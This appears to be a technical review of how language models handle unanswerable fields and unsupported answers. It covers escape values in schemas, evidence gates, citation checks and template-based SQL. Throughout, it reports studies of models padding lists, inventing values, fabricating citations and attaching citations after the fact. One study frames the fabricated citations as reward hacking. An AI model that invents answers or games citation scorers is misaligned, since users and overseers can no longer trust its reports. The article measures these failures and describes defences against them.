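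A schema required at least three requests from an email that contained only one. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence that requested nothing, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". When constrained decoding enforced the minimum, 90.1% of the lists had more entries than the document had items. Allowing "N/A" as an entry, and mentioning it in the instruction, cut this to 51.0%. The two smallest models rarely used "N/A" and still padded 89.6% and 83.0% of their lists, which implies an average of about 39% for the other six.

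The comparison closest to PhantomFill used 105 documents with nothing to list. When the schema enforced a minimum of one entry, 82.4% of outputs contained at least one false entry. Allowing "N/A" lowered the rate to 30.0%, below the 34.9% for a schema with no minimum.

So open-weight models can use an escape value, at least in some settings. The difference from PhantomFill may come from the models, several of which were larger, or from the explicit instruction to use "N/A". The task also differed, and finding no requests in an email may be easier than recognizing that a like count doesn't show what people thought.

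Other results suggest that models often underuse the option to abstain. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), doctors and language models graded answers to medical questions and could decline to grade them. The doctors declined more often as the questions got harder, while the models rarely declined.

A model faces a related problem when it calls a function in another program and has to fill in the function's inputs. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) withheld one of the necessary values in 107 pairs of test cases. Seven models chose correctly between acting and holding back 70% to 82% of the time.

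### How benchmarks score an empty field

Whether developers notice these failures depends partly on how their tests score null. Two unrelated papers, both called *ExtractBench*, take different approaches to it.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between fields that contain a value, fields marked null, and fields the model left out. Supplying a value when the correct entry is null is a hallucination, and leaving out a field when the document has a value is an omission. The paper separates the two because an invented value puts false information into a database, while an omission only loses true information. Its headline pass rate still counts each field as either passed or failed, but a user with the detailed results could weight the two errors differently.

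In the later benchmark, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, score a missing field as if it were null.

| Correct entry | Model's entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a value | the same value | correct |
| a value | a different value | miss |
| a value | null or left out | miss |
| null | null or left out | correct |
| null | a value | miss |

Giving credit for null when a field is blank gives models a reason to leave it blank, which many tests don't do because all their questions are answerable. But null earns credit only if the document has no answer, even when the model returns it because it is unsure. Let b be the probability that the field is blank and q the probability that the model's best guess is right. Null earns b points on average and the guess earns q, so to maximize its score the model should return null only when b is larger than q. If a form clearly has something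 handwritten in a box but the model can't read it, b is zero and any guess scores at least as well as null. Right-or-wrong grading therefore still encourages guessing on the fields where the model should say it is unsure.

A null value can mean "not stated", "illegible" or "page missing". If a schema offers only null for all three, a person has to work out which one applies. On scanned forms, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues record an unmarked checkbox as false, but use null if the page with the checkbox is missing from the file.

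*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models extract data from images. It does not score some optional fields that have little to do with the user's request, so models can invent values there without losing points. Even with those fields excluded, the best models got every scored field right for at most about 19% of images, although they produced valid output more than 95% of the time. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a system for planning changes to genomes, uses finer categories, classifying each required field as an unsupported assertion, a qualified estimate, an abstention, a missing field or a reply that the software could not parse.

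### What the model vendors provide

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a structured-output mode that enforces a schema. OpenAI's version launched in 2024 with a separate refusal field in the response, so that a program could detect when the model had declined a request on safety grounds. Developers have to provide for abstention in the schema itself, because the refusal field doesn't cover missing information, such as a notice period that a lease never states. OpenAI's launch version also made every field required, so the model had to give an answer unless the developer had added null to the field's permitted values.

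These modes also reject some schemas. Ferguson and colleagues ran 210 extractions with the schema in the prompt, then repeated them with each vendor's structured-output mode. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. Much of the drop came from rejected schemas, including the one for résumés, where valid outputs fell from 26 of 42 to none. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 87% to 70%, but GPT-5.2's on research papers rose from 6% to 51%. The models date from 2025, and the vendors may have relaxed their schema limits since.

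Ferguson and colleagues suggest another reason for the failures. When the schema is only in the prompt, a model that runs into difficulty can skip a field or write null, even if the schema doesn't provide for it. Enforcing the schema removes these ways of abstaining, so a developer should first check that the schema itself includes one.

### Whether the format lowers accuracy

Developers may hesitate to add status and reason fields if structured output makes models worse at answering. Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free text with four formats, including JSON. For the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered average accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model. With enforcement, the loss was 2.3 to 8.7 points.

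Three of the four commercial models did slightly better when asked for a format than in free text, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 5.2 points lower. Enforcing JSON did little harm to the three newer models, but GPT-5.4 nano did much worse when the software enforced other formats.

Nguyen and colleagues found no such harm from enforcement. They tested open-weight models with the same prompt and required format, and constrained decoding consistently matched or beat free generation. Their results may differ from those of Lee and colleagues partly because of scoring. Nguyen and colleagues mark an answer wrong if software cannot extract it in the required format, so preventing format errors raises the score. Lee and colleagues look for the answer in other ways if the format is broken, so enforcement raises the score less. Both groups agree that the request for a format matters more than the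 decoder.

The evidence on whether strict output formats reduce accuracy is mixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one study in which strict enforcement cut accuracy by up to 8.7 points, and another that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) offers a plausible reason why small models would lose the most accuracy. They may need to write out intermediate steps, and a rigid schema leaves no room for that. Lee and colleagues found that most of the lost accuracy came back when the model reasoned freely first and then formatted its answer.

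Even the larger of these losses are small compared with the rise in GPT-5.5's fabrication rate from 2% to 100%. When a field may have no answer, the values the schema permits matter far more than whether the output is JSON.

### Escape values on answerable questions

Giving models an option to abstain can also make them abstain too often. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three small commercial models logic problems whose correct answer was always true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems. When given the problems they had answered "Unknown" again without that option, the models got about 66% right.

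They conclude that the extra option itself triggers much of this abstention, more than real uncertainty does. Their evidence is that the models chose unrelated words such as "Cerulean" nearly as often when these replaced "Unknown". One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

The abstentions were more useful than this suggests. Without the option, the models got about 21% of the problems wrong. With it, they answered about 65% of the problems and got about 9% of those wrong. They would have got about 34% of the declined problems wrong, so the rejection precision was well above chance. But they also withheld about a quarter of the answers they would have got right. By the cost rule for gates, the option is worth having only if an abstention is less than about a third as bad as an error. The models would have got about 66% of the declined problems right, which reflects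 fairly weak knowledge, since a coin toss gets half of such problems right.

Some of these replies may not have been abstentions. Both sets of problems come from collections in which "Unknown" is a valid answer, meaning the stated facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that fails to find a proof may answer "Unknown" because it wrongly concludes that none exists. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen "Unknown", the models attributed it to the problem rather than to their own ability at least 94.6% of the time.

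The drop in accuracy from adding "Unknown" depended heavily on the type of question and was smaller in larger models. On multiple-choice questions with four possible answers, it never exceeded 4.2 points. Over-abstention is therefore most likely in a yes-or-no field, such as whether a contract allows subletting.

### Designing the schema

The case for an escape value is strongest when a required field accepts only a closed list of values, because the model cannot add a disclaimer. A free-text field can hold a disclaimer, but null is still better, because a program would otherwise have to recognize "no quote available" and every similar phrase. The instructions should specify when to use the escape value, as Barali and Paudel's did. The possible confusion in Ling and colleagues' experiment is a reason to offer two escape values, one for "the document does not say" and another for "the document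 may say, but I cannot tell". No study here compares one escape value with two, so this inference is reasonable but untested.

A schema should not set a minimum length for a list when the document determines how many items there are. Barali and Paudel found that showing a minimum in the schema, without enforcing it, raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. Adding a line that told models to list whatever was available if there were fewer items brought the share below 34.5%, but the models then missed 24.3% of the true items instead of 17.0%. Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, so automatically checking that each entry appears there would catch only about half of them.

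Software that retries after an error can replace an honest answer with a wrong one. Many libraries send an invalid reply back to the model with the error message. When Barali and Paudel did this with lists shorter than the minimum, the share with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. Retrying can also help. In *PARSE*, Shrimal, Jain and colleagues (2025) had models correct their output after checks for missing fields, values absent from the input, and broken rules. On a set of web pages, this and related changes to the extraction process raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 24.5% to 89.2%. It is safer to retry after a malformed or unsupported value but accept an escape value as a complete answer.

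A reason field, or free reasoning before the form, gives the model a chance to detect that something is missing, but the model may not act on it. When Barali and Paudel let Qwen3.5-9B reason first, it padded its outputs more often overall, and its reasoning included a mention of the shortage for 88% to 89% of the padded outputs.

Developers therefore need to test the model and form they plan to use. In PhantomFill, GPT-5.5 used the escape values every time and Sonnet only 10% of the time. Sonnet's behaviour also varied by subject. It invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials but never invented a customer's words. The letting agency could take leases that state a notice period, make copies with that clause deleted, and run both sets through the form. It could then count how often the model invents a period for the copies and how often it returns null for the originals.

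## Requiring evidence before an answer is released

An escape value works only if the model outputs it, and most of the models in PhantomFill rarely did. An evidence gate blocks any answer whose evidence fails a test, even when the model doesn't abstain. The model therefore has to supply evidence with each answer, usually a citation or a quotation.

### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, an early system that combined quotations with abstention. It sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the resulting pages to a large language model, which wrote a short answer followed by a quotation from one of the pages. Constrained decoding kept the quotation exact by allowing the model to write only text from the page inside it.

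This guaranteed that the quotation was genuine, but not that it proved the answer. Menick and colleagues therefore asked people to compare pairs of answers and mark whether each was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to show that it was true. They trained a smaller model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict these judgements. GopherCite wrote up to 64 candidate answers to each question, and the smaller model scored them. If the best candidate scored below a threshold, the system returned "I don't know".

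The researchers tested GopherCite on factual questions that people had typed into Google and on requests for explanations from a Reddit forum. When it answered every question, raters found 80% of the factual answers and 67% of the explanations both plausible and supported. When it answered about 70% of them, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

For every 100 factual questions, it withheld about 13 bad answers and 17 good ones. Its rejection precision, the share of withheld answers that were bad, was about 43%, roughly twice what withholding answers at random would achieve. For the explanations it was about 63%, against 33% at random. This meant losing about a fifth of the good factual answers and a sixth of the good explanations. Each test had only about 120 questions, so these figures are rough.

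Requiring evidence tests whether an answer is supported, which is different from whether it is true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation makes this problem worse. Hardly any web page states that an energy drink does not cause wings to grow, so the true answer is hard to support with a quotation. The same is true of many negative statements and of conclusions that rest on several passages, so a system that accepts only a single quotation as evidence will withhold them even if they are true.

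### The steps of a gate

A fuller gate has six steps. Suppose the letting agency gives its tenants an assistant that answers from their leases, and a tenant asks how much notice to give before moving out.

| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve passages | A question on which the files have nothing at all | An amendment stored in another folder |
| Test whether they suffice | Passages that discuss notice but give no period | A period that the amendment has changed |
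| Generate claims with citations | A claim for which the model admits it has no source | A citation that the model invents |
| Mechanical check | A quotation that isn't in the lease | A genuine quotation about the landlord's notice |
| Support check | The landlord's clause, cited for the tenant's notice | A correct reading of an outdated clause |
| Release, retry or abstain | An answer that failed a test | A wrong answer that passes on a later attempt |

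### Testing whether the material suffices

Retrieval systems rarely signal that they have failed to find an answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that a web cache reports a miss when it lacks a page, but a search by meaning always returns its closest matches, even if the collection doesn't contain the answer. Those passages may name the right people and places but lack the fact needed to answer the question.

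*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient if a reader could draw a plausible, definite answer from it. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille does. The answer does not have to be right, since a running system has no answer key to check it against. Given one example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the definition correctly to 93% of 115 difficult cases that people had labelled.

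Supplying documents made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. But when they did not, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained.

Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient, because the best models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers came from training, some from filling in a missing link, and some from chance on yes-or-no questions. They instead combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's own confidence and set a threshold on the result. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%, though for one model on one dataset the sufficiency verdict added nothing.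 Whether requiring sufficient documents is too strict depends on the use. A lawyer who needs a source to cite, for example, loses little when the system withholds a correct answer that has none.

Telling a model to judge for itself whether the evidence is sufficient works poorly, at least for models small enough to run locally. Chen and colleagues told 12 open-weight models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions that lacked sufficient evidence, and they declined up to 29.7% of those that had it. Phi-4 answered the fewest unsupported questions but also declined 18.3% of the supported ones.

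Chen and colleagues therefore built a separate check that runs before the model writes an answer. It adds up three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model that reads the passages together classifies them as sufficient. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages for the same example, the check ranked the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a commercial frontier model and 50% for chance. The check took 36.5 milliseconds per question. On invented news stories, which the model could not have memorized, it scored 77.3%, while methods that read a finished answer scored between 50.3% and 52.0%, barely above chance. A designer would still have to choose a cut-off, and ranking accuracy doesn't determine the resulting coverage or risk.

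Tests of whether a program can recognize sufficient evidence are easy to get wrong. If researchers make a set of passages insufficient by deleting one, a program can do well just by counting passages. On one of the six datasets, counting alone ranked the sufficient set above the insufficient one in 89.1% of pairs.

A single verdict for the whole question can also be too coarse. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that the documents cover only in part, where a model should answer some parts and abstain on others. If the tenant asks about both notice and the deposit, and the lease covers only the deposit, the assistant should answer the part about the deposit and abstain on notice.

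Misleading evidence is a harder problem than missing evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, put the passage among four others that contained no answer, and counted only abstention as correct. An instruction to abstain worked well for small models when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. A sufficiency test would not help either, because the altered passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. Nothing else in the material contradicts the passage, so only knowledge from outside the documents could expose the error.

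### Checking that the source exists

A system that requires citations may get invented ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study, compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the assistants but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points across twelve models. A scorer trained only on the surface features of citations rated the assistants' output higher 86% of the time, because it rewarded quantity. A release check that only counted citations would have the same flaw.

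A mechanical check uses code to test whether a cited source exists or whether a quotation appears in it. Checking a quotation from a supplied document takes only a string search, but references to the wider literature are harder to check. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on 2,526 references, a mix of real references and 14 kinds of false ones. Looking up each reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, caught 21.8% of the false references and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the real ones. The lookup cannot catch a false reference that has a real DOI, and many references have no DOI.

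Language models that judged the references from memory caught more, but their false alarm rates ranged from 5.0% to 70.2%. Letting GPT-5.1 search databases raised its detection rate from 83.7% to 96.7%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 41.1% to 47.8%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match. A rule-based program that passed only its uncertain cases to a language model did best, catching 99.0% of false references with a 3.7% false alarm rate. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper limit.

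Even that false alarm rate would be a problem for a gate that blocks the whole answer after any alarm. If an answer cites ten real works and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.963¹⁰, or about 31%, so the gate would withhold nearly a third of such answers. Removing only the flagged claim or having a person look up the reference would be less wasteful.

### Sources that exist but do not support the claim

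*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a real citation fails to support the claim attached to it. Models answered questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-up questions in each conversation, and had to cite sources for factual claims. An automated judge fetched the full text of the sources, including PDFs, and checked separately whether each source existed and whether it contained what the model claimed. One model cited a real paper on the SimpleQA test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although that paper asks for answers that do not change over time.

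These are the failure rates for claims about research papers:

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Either fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

Web search removed most of the bad references but left much of the unsupported content. With search on, a perfect check of whether each reference was sound would have caught only about 12% of GPT-5.2's bad claims and 24% of Opus's. This was partly because the models could not open PDFs from their search results, so they often cited papers they had not read in full. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

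Judging whether a source supports a claim is also harder than judging whether the source exists. In a sample of just over 120 claims, the automated judge agreed with the human consensus on 97.0% of reference judgements but only 87.9% of content judgements. The two people who checked those claims agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgements, so no checker could match both of them every time.

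### A quotation for every label

Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested how requiring a supporting quotation affects a model's answers. They gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 randomized cancer trials from six leading journals. For each trial, the model had to choose whether it admitted patients with localized disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both or neither. The model could also answer "unclear", which counted as an abstention. In a separate version of the task, it also had to quote text from the abstract that supported its answer. The researchers ran each version three times.

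Code accepted a quotation only if it appeared in the abstract as one unbroken string, ignoring differences in spacing. For the support check, all three models judged whether the quotation supported the label, seeing only the label and the quotation.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, label only | 86.2% | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| Coverage, with quotation | 84.3% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
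| Accuracy, label only | 78.5% | 93.0% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy, with quotation | 77.5% | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Macro-F1, label only | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.828 |
| Macro-F1, with quotation | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.777 |
| Genuine quotations, as a share of those given | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Labels judged supported, depending on the judge | 73.8–78.8% | 48.0–59.0% | 67.2–73.5% |
| Macro-F1, supported labels only | 0.924–0.947 | 0.932–0.951 | 0.856–0.917 |

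Accuracy here is the share of all 200 trials the model labelled correctly by majority vote over its three runs, so abstentions lower it. Macro-F1 excludes abstentions. For each of the four labels, it combines the share of true cases the model found with the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct. It then averages the four scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

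The quotation requirement lowered coverage by 1.5 to 5.5 points. Most of Gemini's loss of coverage came from outputs in the wrong format, not from extra abstentions. Accuracy did not rise for any model. The small drops for GPT-5.2 and Gemini could easily be due to chance, but Claude's six-point drop was statistically significant.

The models' most common mistake was to label a trial "metastatic" when it admitted both groups. A passage in an abstract may mention only one of the groups, so requiring a single quotation could lead a model to choose the narrower label. Windisch and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they suggest letting models give several short quotations.

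Nearly all the quotations were genuine, and discarding the few labels without a genuine quotation changed macro-F1 by no more than 0.003. The support check, which kept only the labels that a judge rated as supported, had more effect. It raised macro-F1 in eight of the nine combinations of model and judge, but cut coverage to roughly 62–66% for GPT-5.2, 45–55% for Gemini and 64–69% for Claude.

Whether the filter is worth the lost coverage varies by model. For Claude, it cut coverage by 25 to 31 points and raised macro-F1 by 0.08 to 0.14. For Gemini, it discarded about half of the labels and raised macro-F1 by 0.006 at most, so most of the discarded labels must have been right, even though Gemini's quotations did not prove them. Because the filter withholds correct answers that lack proof, it is a poor fit for a designer who mainly wants correct labels.

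No doctor checked the judges' verdicts, so the 48% to 79% of labels judged supported is only an estimate of how many really were.

### When a support score ranks answers badly

Long claims need a finer check than one verdict on one quotation. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split each scientific claim or question into the conditions a conclusion requires. They then compared every condition with every sentence of the evidence, using an entailment model, a small model trained to tell whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The system abstained if the resulting score was too low.

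Abdaljalil and colleagues report that abstention greatly reduced errors. But in their results for PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, withholding the least certain fifth of answers raised the error rate for all six language models they tested. With GPT-4o mini, it rose from 51.5% to 56.0%, whereas withholding answers at random would have left it unchanged on average. On a second dataset, of scientific claims, the same step lowered the error rate from about 60% to about 50%.

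The scoring method may explain the poor ranking. It uses the clearest result among the essential conditions, so a claim can score high when one condition is well supported and the others have no evidence. Using the weakest condition would be more cautious.

### Citations added after the answer

Even a citation that supports the claim can misrepresent where the answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model also relied on that source. A model may write an answer from memory and then attach a passage that fits, which they call post-rationalization. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

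In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a control and a smaller model. They copied four words from the model's answer into a retrieved passage the model had not cited, then asked the question again. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger. After the change, it cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there. Citations moved this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on web pages.

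The control compared these results with what the model cited when the four words were absent. In one version of the test the raw rate was 79% to 90%, but only because the model had already cited those passages for other sentences. The earlier 57% figure came from a different model and a test without this control, so the two results are not directly comparable. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of their model trained with rewards for correct final answers, and none cited more faithfully.

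An unfaithful citation does little harm if the passage supports the claim, since the reader can still check it. It becomes dangerous when the model's memory and the documents disagree, for example because a lease has changed. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) created such disagreements by replacing a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. If the model still gave the original value, it had answered from memory.

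This happened for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model. The rate also depended on the size of the change. For one seven-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when they moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation.

The entailment models that Abbas and colleagues tried as support checks did no better than chance at catching these cases, even though the cited passage now gives a different date. They attribute this to answering models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That may well explain ordinary cases, but in this experiment no passage agreed with the answer, because the researchers had removed the original value from all of them. The checker failed to detect the changed date in a passage that otherwise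 matched.

Searching for the date would have worked better. The cited passage contained the claimed value in 96.5% of the cited answers that the same seven-billion-parameter model took from the documents, but in none of its 35 answers from memory. A gate can therefore work much better if code checks names, numbers and dates as well as whole quotations. A frontier model might also notice a wrong date that a small entailment model misses, though Abbas and colleagues did not test this.

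### When sources conflict

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a gate from three measurements, each between 0 and 1. Agreement (A) is the share of three sampled answers that match the most common one. Stability (P) is the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a reworded version. Overlap (C) is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied documents. The gate combines them into a score for missing support:

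S = 1 − (A + P + C) ÷ 3

It blocks the answer if S is above 0.55, which happens when the three measurements add up to less than 1.35.

Hintsanen tested the gate alone and with an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, using three older OpenAI models and 50 items. The items included ten answerable questions, ten unanswerable ones, ten with conflicting sources, ten with related but inadequate documents, and ten unanswerable questions with a demand for a confident reply. The table gives the share of all items on which the system answered when it should have abstained.

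| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the gate alone failed on seven of the ten items with conflicting sources. The model picked one source and kept to it, so its answers were consistent and used words from the documents, and the gate could not distinguish them from well-supported answers. Agreement was at least 0.67, stability at least 0.46 and overlap at least 0.26 in these cases. Even with all three at their lowest, S would be 1 − 1.39 ÷ 3 = 0.54, just low enough for release.

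Another weakness of the formula is that perfect agreement and stability give an S of 0.33 even when none of the answer's words come from the documents, so the gate can release a claim with no evidence. That rarely happened in a further test of 100 questions with no documents, where the gate blocked 98% to 100% of the answers. But two of the gate's three measurements test whether the model's answers are consistent, and a confident mistake can pass those tests.

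Hintsanen concludes that a system needs both the gate and the instruction, but the 50 items give little support for this. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the instruction alone did as well as the combination, and the models declined one of the ten answerable questions with or without the gate. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding the gate prevented one error in 50. Better evidence comes from the questions without documents, where GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed the instruction only 62% of the time and the gate stopped the remaining answers. A gate of this kind is therefore most useful for a model that follows instructions unreliably. It is also expensive, at about 22 model calls per question.

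In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction and abstained in every task with contradictory evidence, while many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest. Hintsanen suggests adding a step that checks the sources for disagreement before considering the model's answer. If it finds any, the system could also show the user both versions, which is often more useful than abstaining.

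### Releasing, retrying or abstaining

If the evidence fails the sufficiency test, the system should search again, with different words or in a larger collection. If a quotation doesn't match because the model dropped a word, the model can copy it again. If the passage doesn't support the claim, rewriting the answer may only make the same mistake more persuasive.

Each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass the check. If the check passes 10% of wrong answers, and the model makes three independent attempts at a question it always gets wrong, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Designers should limit attempts and allow a new answer only when there is new evidence or a specific fault to correct. They also need to measure risk on the loop's final output, since the error rate of a single check will understate it.

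The system can also release part of an answer by checking each claim separately, keeping the supported ones and marking the others as unsupported. Removing a claim can mislead readers, however, if that claim stated an exception to the rest.

### What no gate can fix

A gate tests whether an answer agrees with its sources, so it will pass an answer that accurately repeats a source's error. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. Menick and colleagues doubted that a list of approved sources would solve this, because even good reference works contain errors and no list covers every subject. Outdated sources cause the same problem. A tax assistant's answer will pass every check if it accurately quotes last year's allowance. Recording when each document took effect and removing outdated versions does more to prevent this than a stricter gate.

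A source can also be accurate but incomplete. In the study by Windisch and colleagues, the two people who labelled the trials initially disagreed on nine. For seven of these, the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, while the full paper showed that the trial also admitted patients with localized disease. A model could wrongly label such a trial "metastatic" and support the label with a genuine, relevant quotation from the abstract.

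A gate also cannot check a document that the search did not find. If the agency's assistant retrieves the original lease but not the amendment that changed the notice period, an answer giving the old period will look complete and well supported. A sufficiency test can detect that a fact is missing, but not that a document outside the search results contradicts a fact in them.

Finally, the judge may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Windisch and colleagues conclude that a model can judge its own quotations, since each model rejected many of its own, but their figures give some reason to use a different judge. Claude and Gemini accepted almost the same share of Claude's labels (73.2% and 73.5%), but macro-F1 was 0.856 for the labels Claude accepted and 0.917 for those Gemini accepted. GPT-5.2 and Claude each accepted about 74% of GPT-5.2's labels, and macro-F1 was again higher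 with the outside judge, at 0.947 against 0.924. These are small differences from a single study, and models from different companies can still share errors because they learn from much of the same text.

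## Systems that cannot express an unsupported answer

An evidence gate checks an answer after the model writes it, and some wrong answers pass. In a stricter design, the model never writes the answer. Databases suit this design because they can compute an exact figure from the right query. Language models can translate ordinary questions into SQL, the query language most databases use, but a wrong translation often returns a believable number. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a database that recorded attendance at shows but not capacity. When asked for the average "attendance capacity", a model wrote a query that averaged the attendance figures, and the database returned 1,326.4.

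### Separating the question from the value

*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes letting a component that can make things up affect which question the system answers, but never the value it returns. The paper draws on a system Wu led at Apple, which gave sales staff retail figures for about two years. It divides the work into four roles.

| Role | Task | Can a language model do it? |
|---|---|---|
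| Interpreter | Pick out the product, place, date and so on, leaving any gaps unfilled | Yes |
| Elicitor | Ask the user for what is missing | Yes |
| Grounder | Match the request to a question the system can answer, or report that it can't | No |
| Compiler | Turn that question into a query, always the same one | No |

The grounder works from a list of question templates with blanks for details such as the product and city. Wu's system had a few thousand templates. Someone who knows the database writes each template and records which table holds the answer, which column each blank refers to and how to add up the figures. If a request fits no template, the system has no query to run. Wu calls this structural abstention.

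Each request has one of three outcomes. If it matches a template, the system restates the question in plain language and runs the query only after the user confirms. If something is missing, the system prompts the user for it. For example, a user who types only "sales" has to specify which products and where. If the request is inconsistent, the system identifies the conflict and prompts the user to resolve it. If further prompts aren't helping, the system lists the closest questions it can answer.

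### One question answered and one declined

Suppose a user wants to know which stores sold ten or fewer Phone 11s on 19 September 2023 and had more than five in stock. The interpreter extracts the model, the date, the two measures and the two limits. The grounder finds a template that fits, and the user confirms the restated question. The compiler then writes a query like this one, which simplifies Wu's example:

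```sql
SELECT store, SUM(units_sold)
FROM daily_sales_by_model
WHERE model = 'Phone 11' AND day = '2023-09-19'
GROUP BY store
HAVING SUM(units_sold) <= 10
   AND SUM(units_in_stock) > 5
```

The database does all the arithmetic. A question about a whole product family instead of one model would use a different table, which the template for that question already specifies.

The declined request asks for sales at premium-tier and standard authorized stores in one city. The request is ambiguous because a store can belong to both classes. If premium stores sold 300 phones and standard stores sold 500, and 100 of each figure came from stores in both classes, adding the two gives 800, while counting each sale once gives 700. The user might want either total, or two separate figures. Wu's system returns a message saying that the user has named two classes and should request one at a time. A model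 writing its own SQL might return 700 or 800, and a user who can't read the query wouldn't know which total it was.

### Abstaining without a confidence estimate

The more common approach is to generate a query and then estimate whether to trust it, so it depends on the estimate being good. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, examined a threshold meant to limit wrong answers to 10% of all questions. Two SQL experts judged that the two models checked had answered 20.0% and 17.2% of all questions wrongly. Structural abstention needs no such estimate, because the grounder only has to check whether a template fits.

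A language model can signal failure by returning an escape value, such as null, instead of an answer. Wu's argument that a model can't act as the grounder because it has no such signal is therefore too strong, but in practice models don't use escape values reliably. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 1,800 flawed database questions and the 1,800 sound questions they were made from, and let the models return null instead of a query. One flawed question asked about "the person with id 5" in a database that had no table of people, and a model could assume, without saying so, that the question meant an actor.

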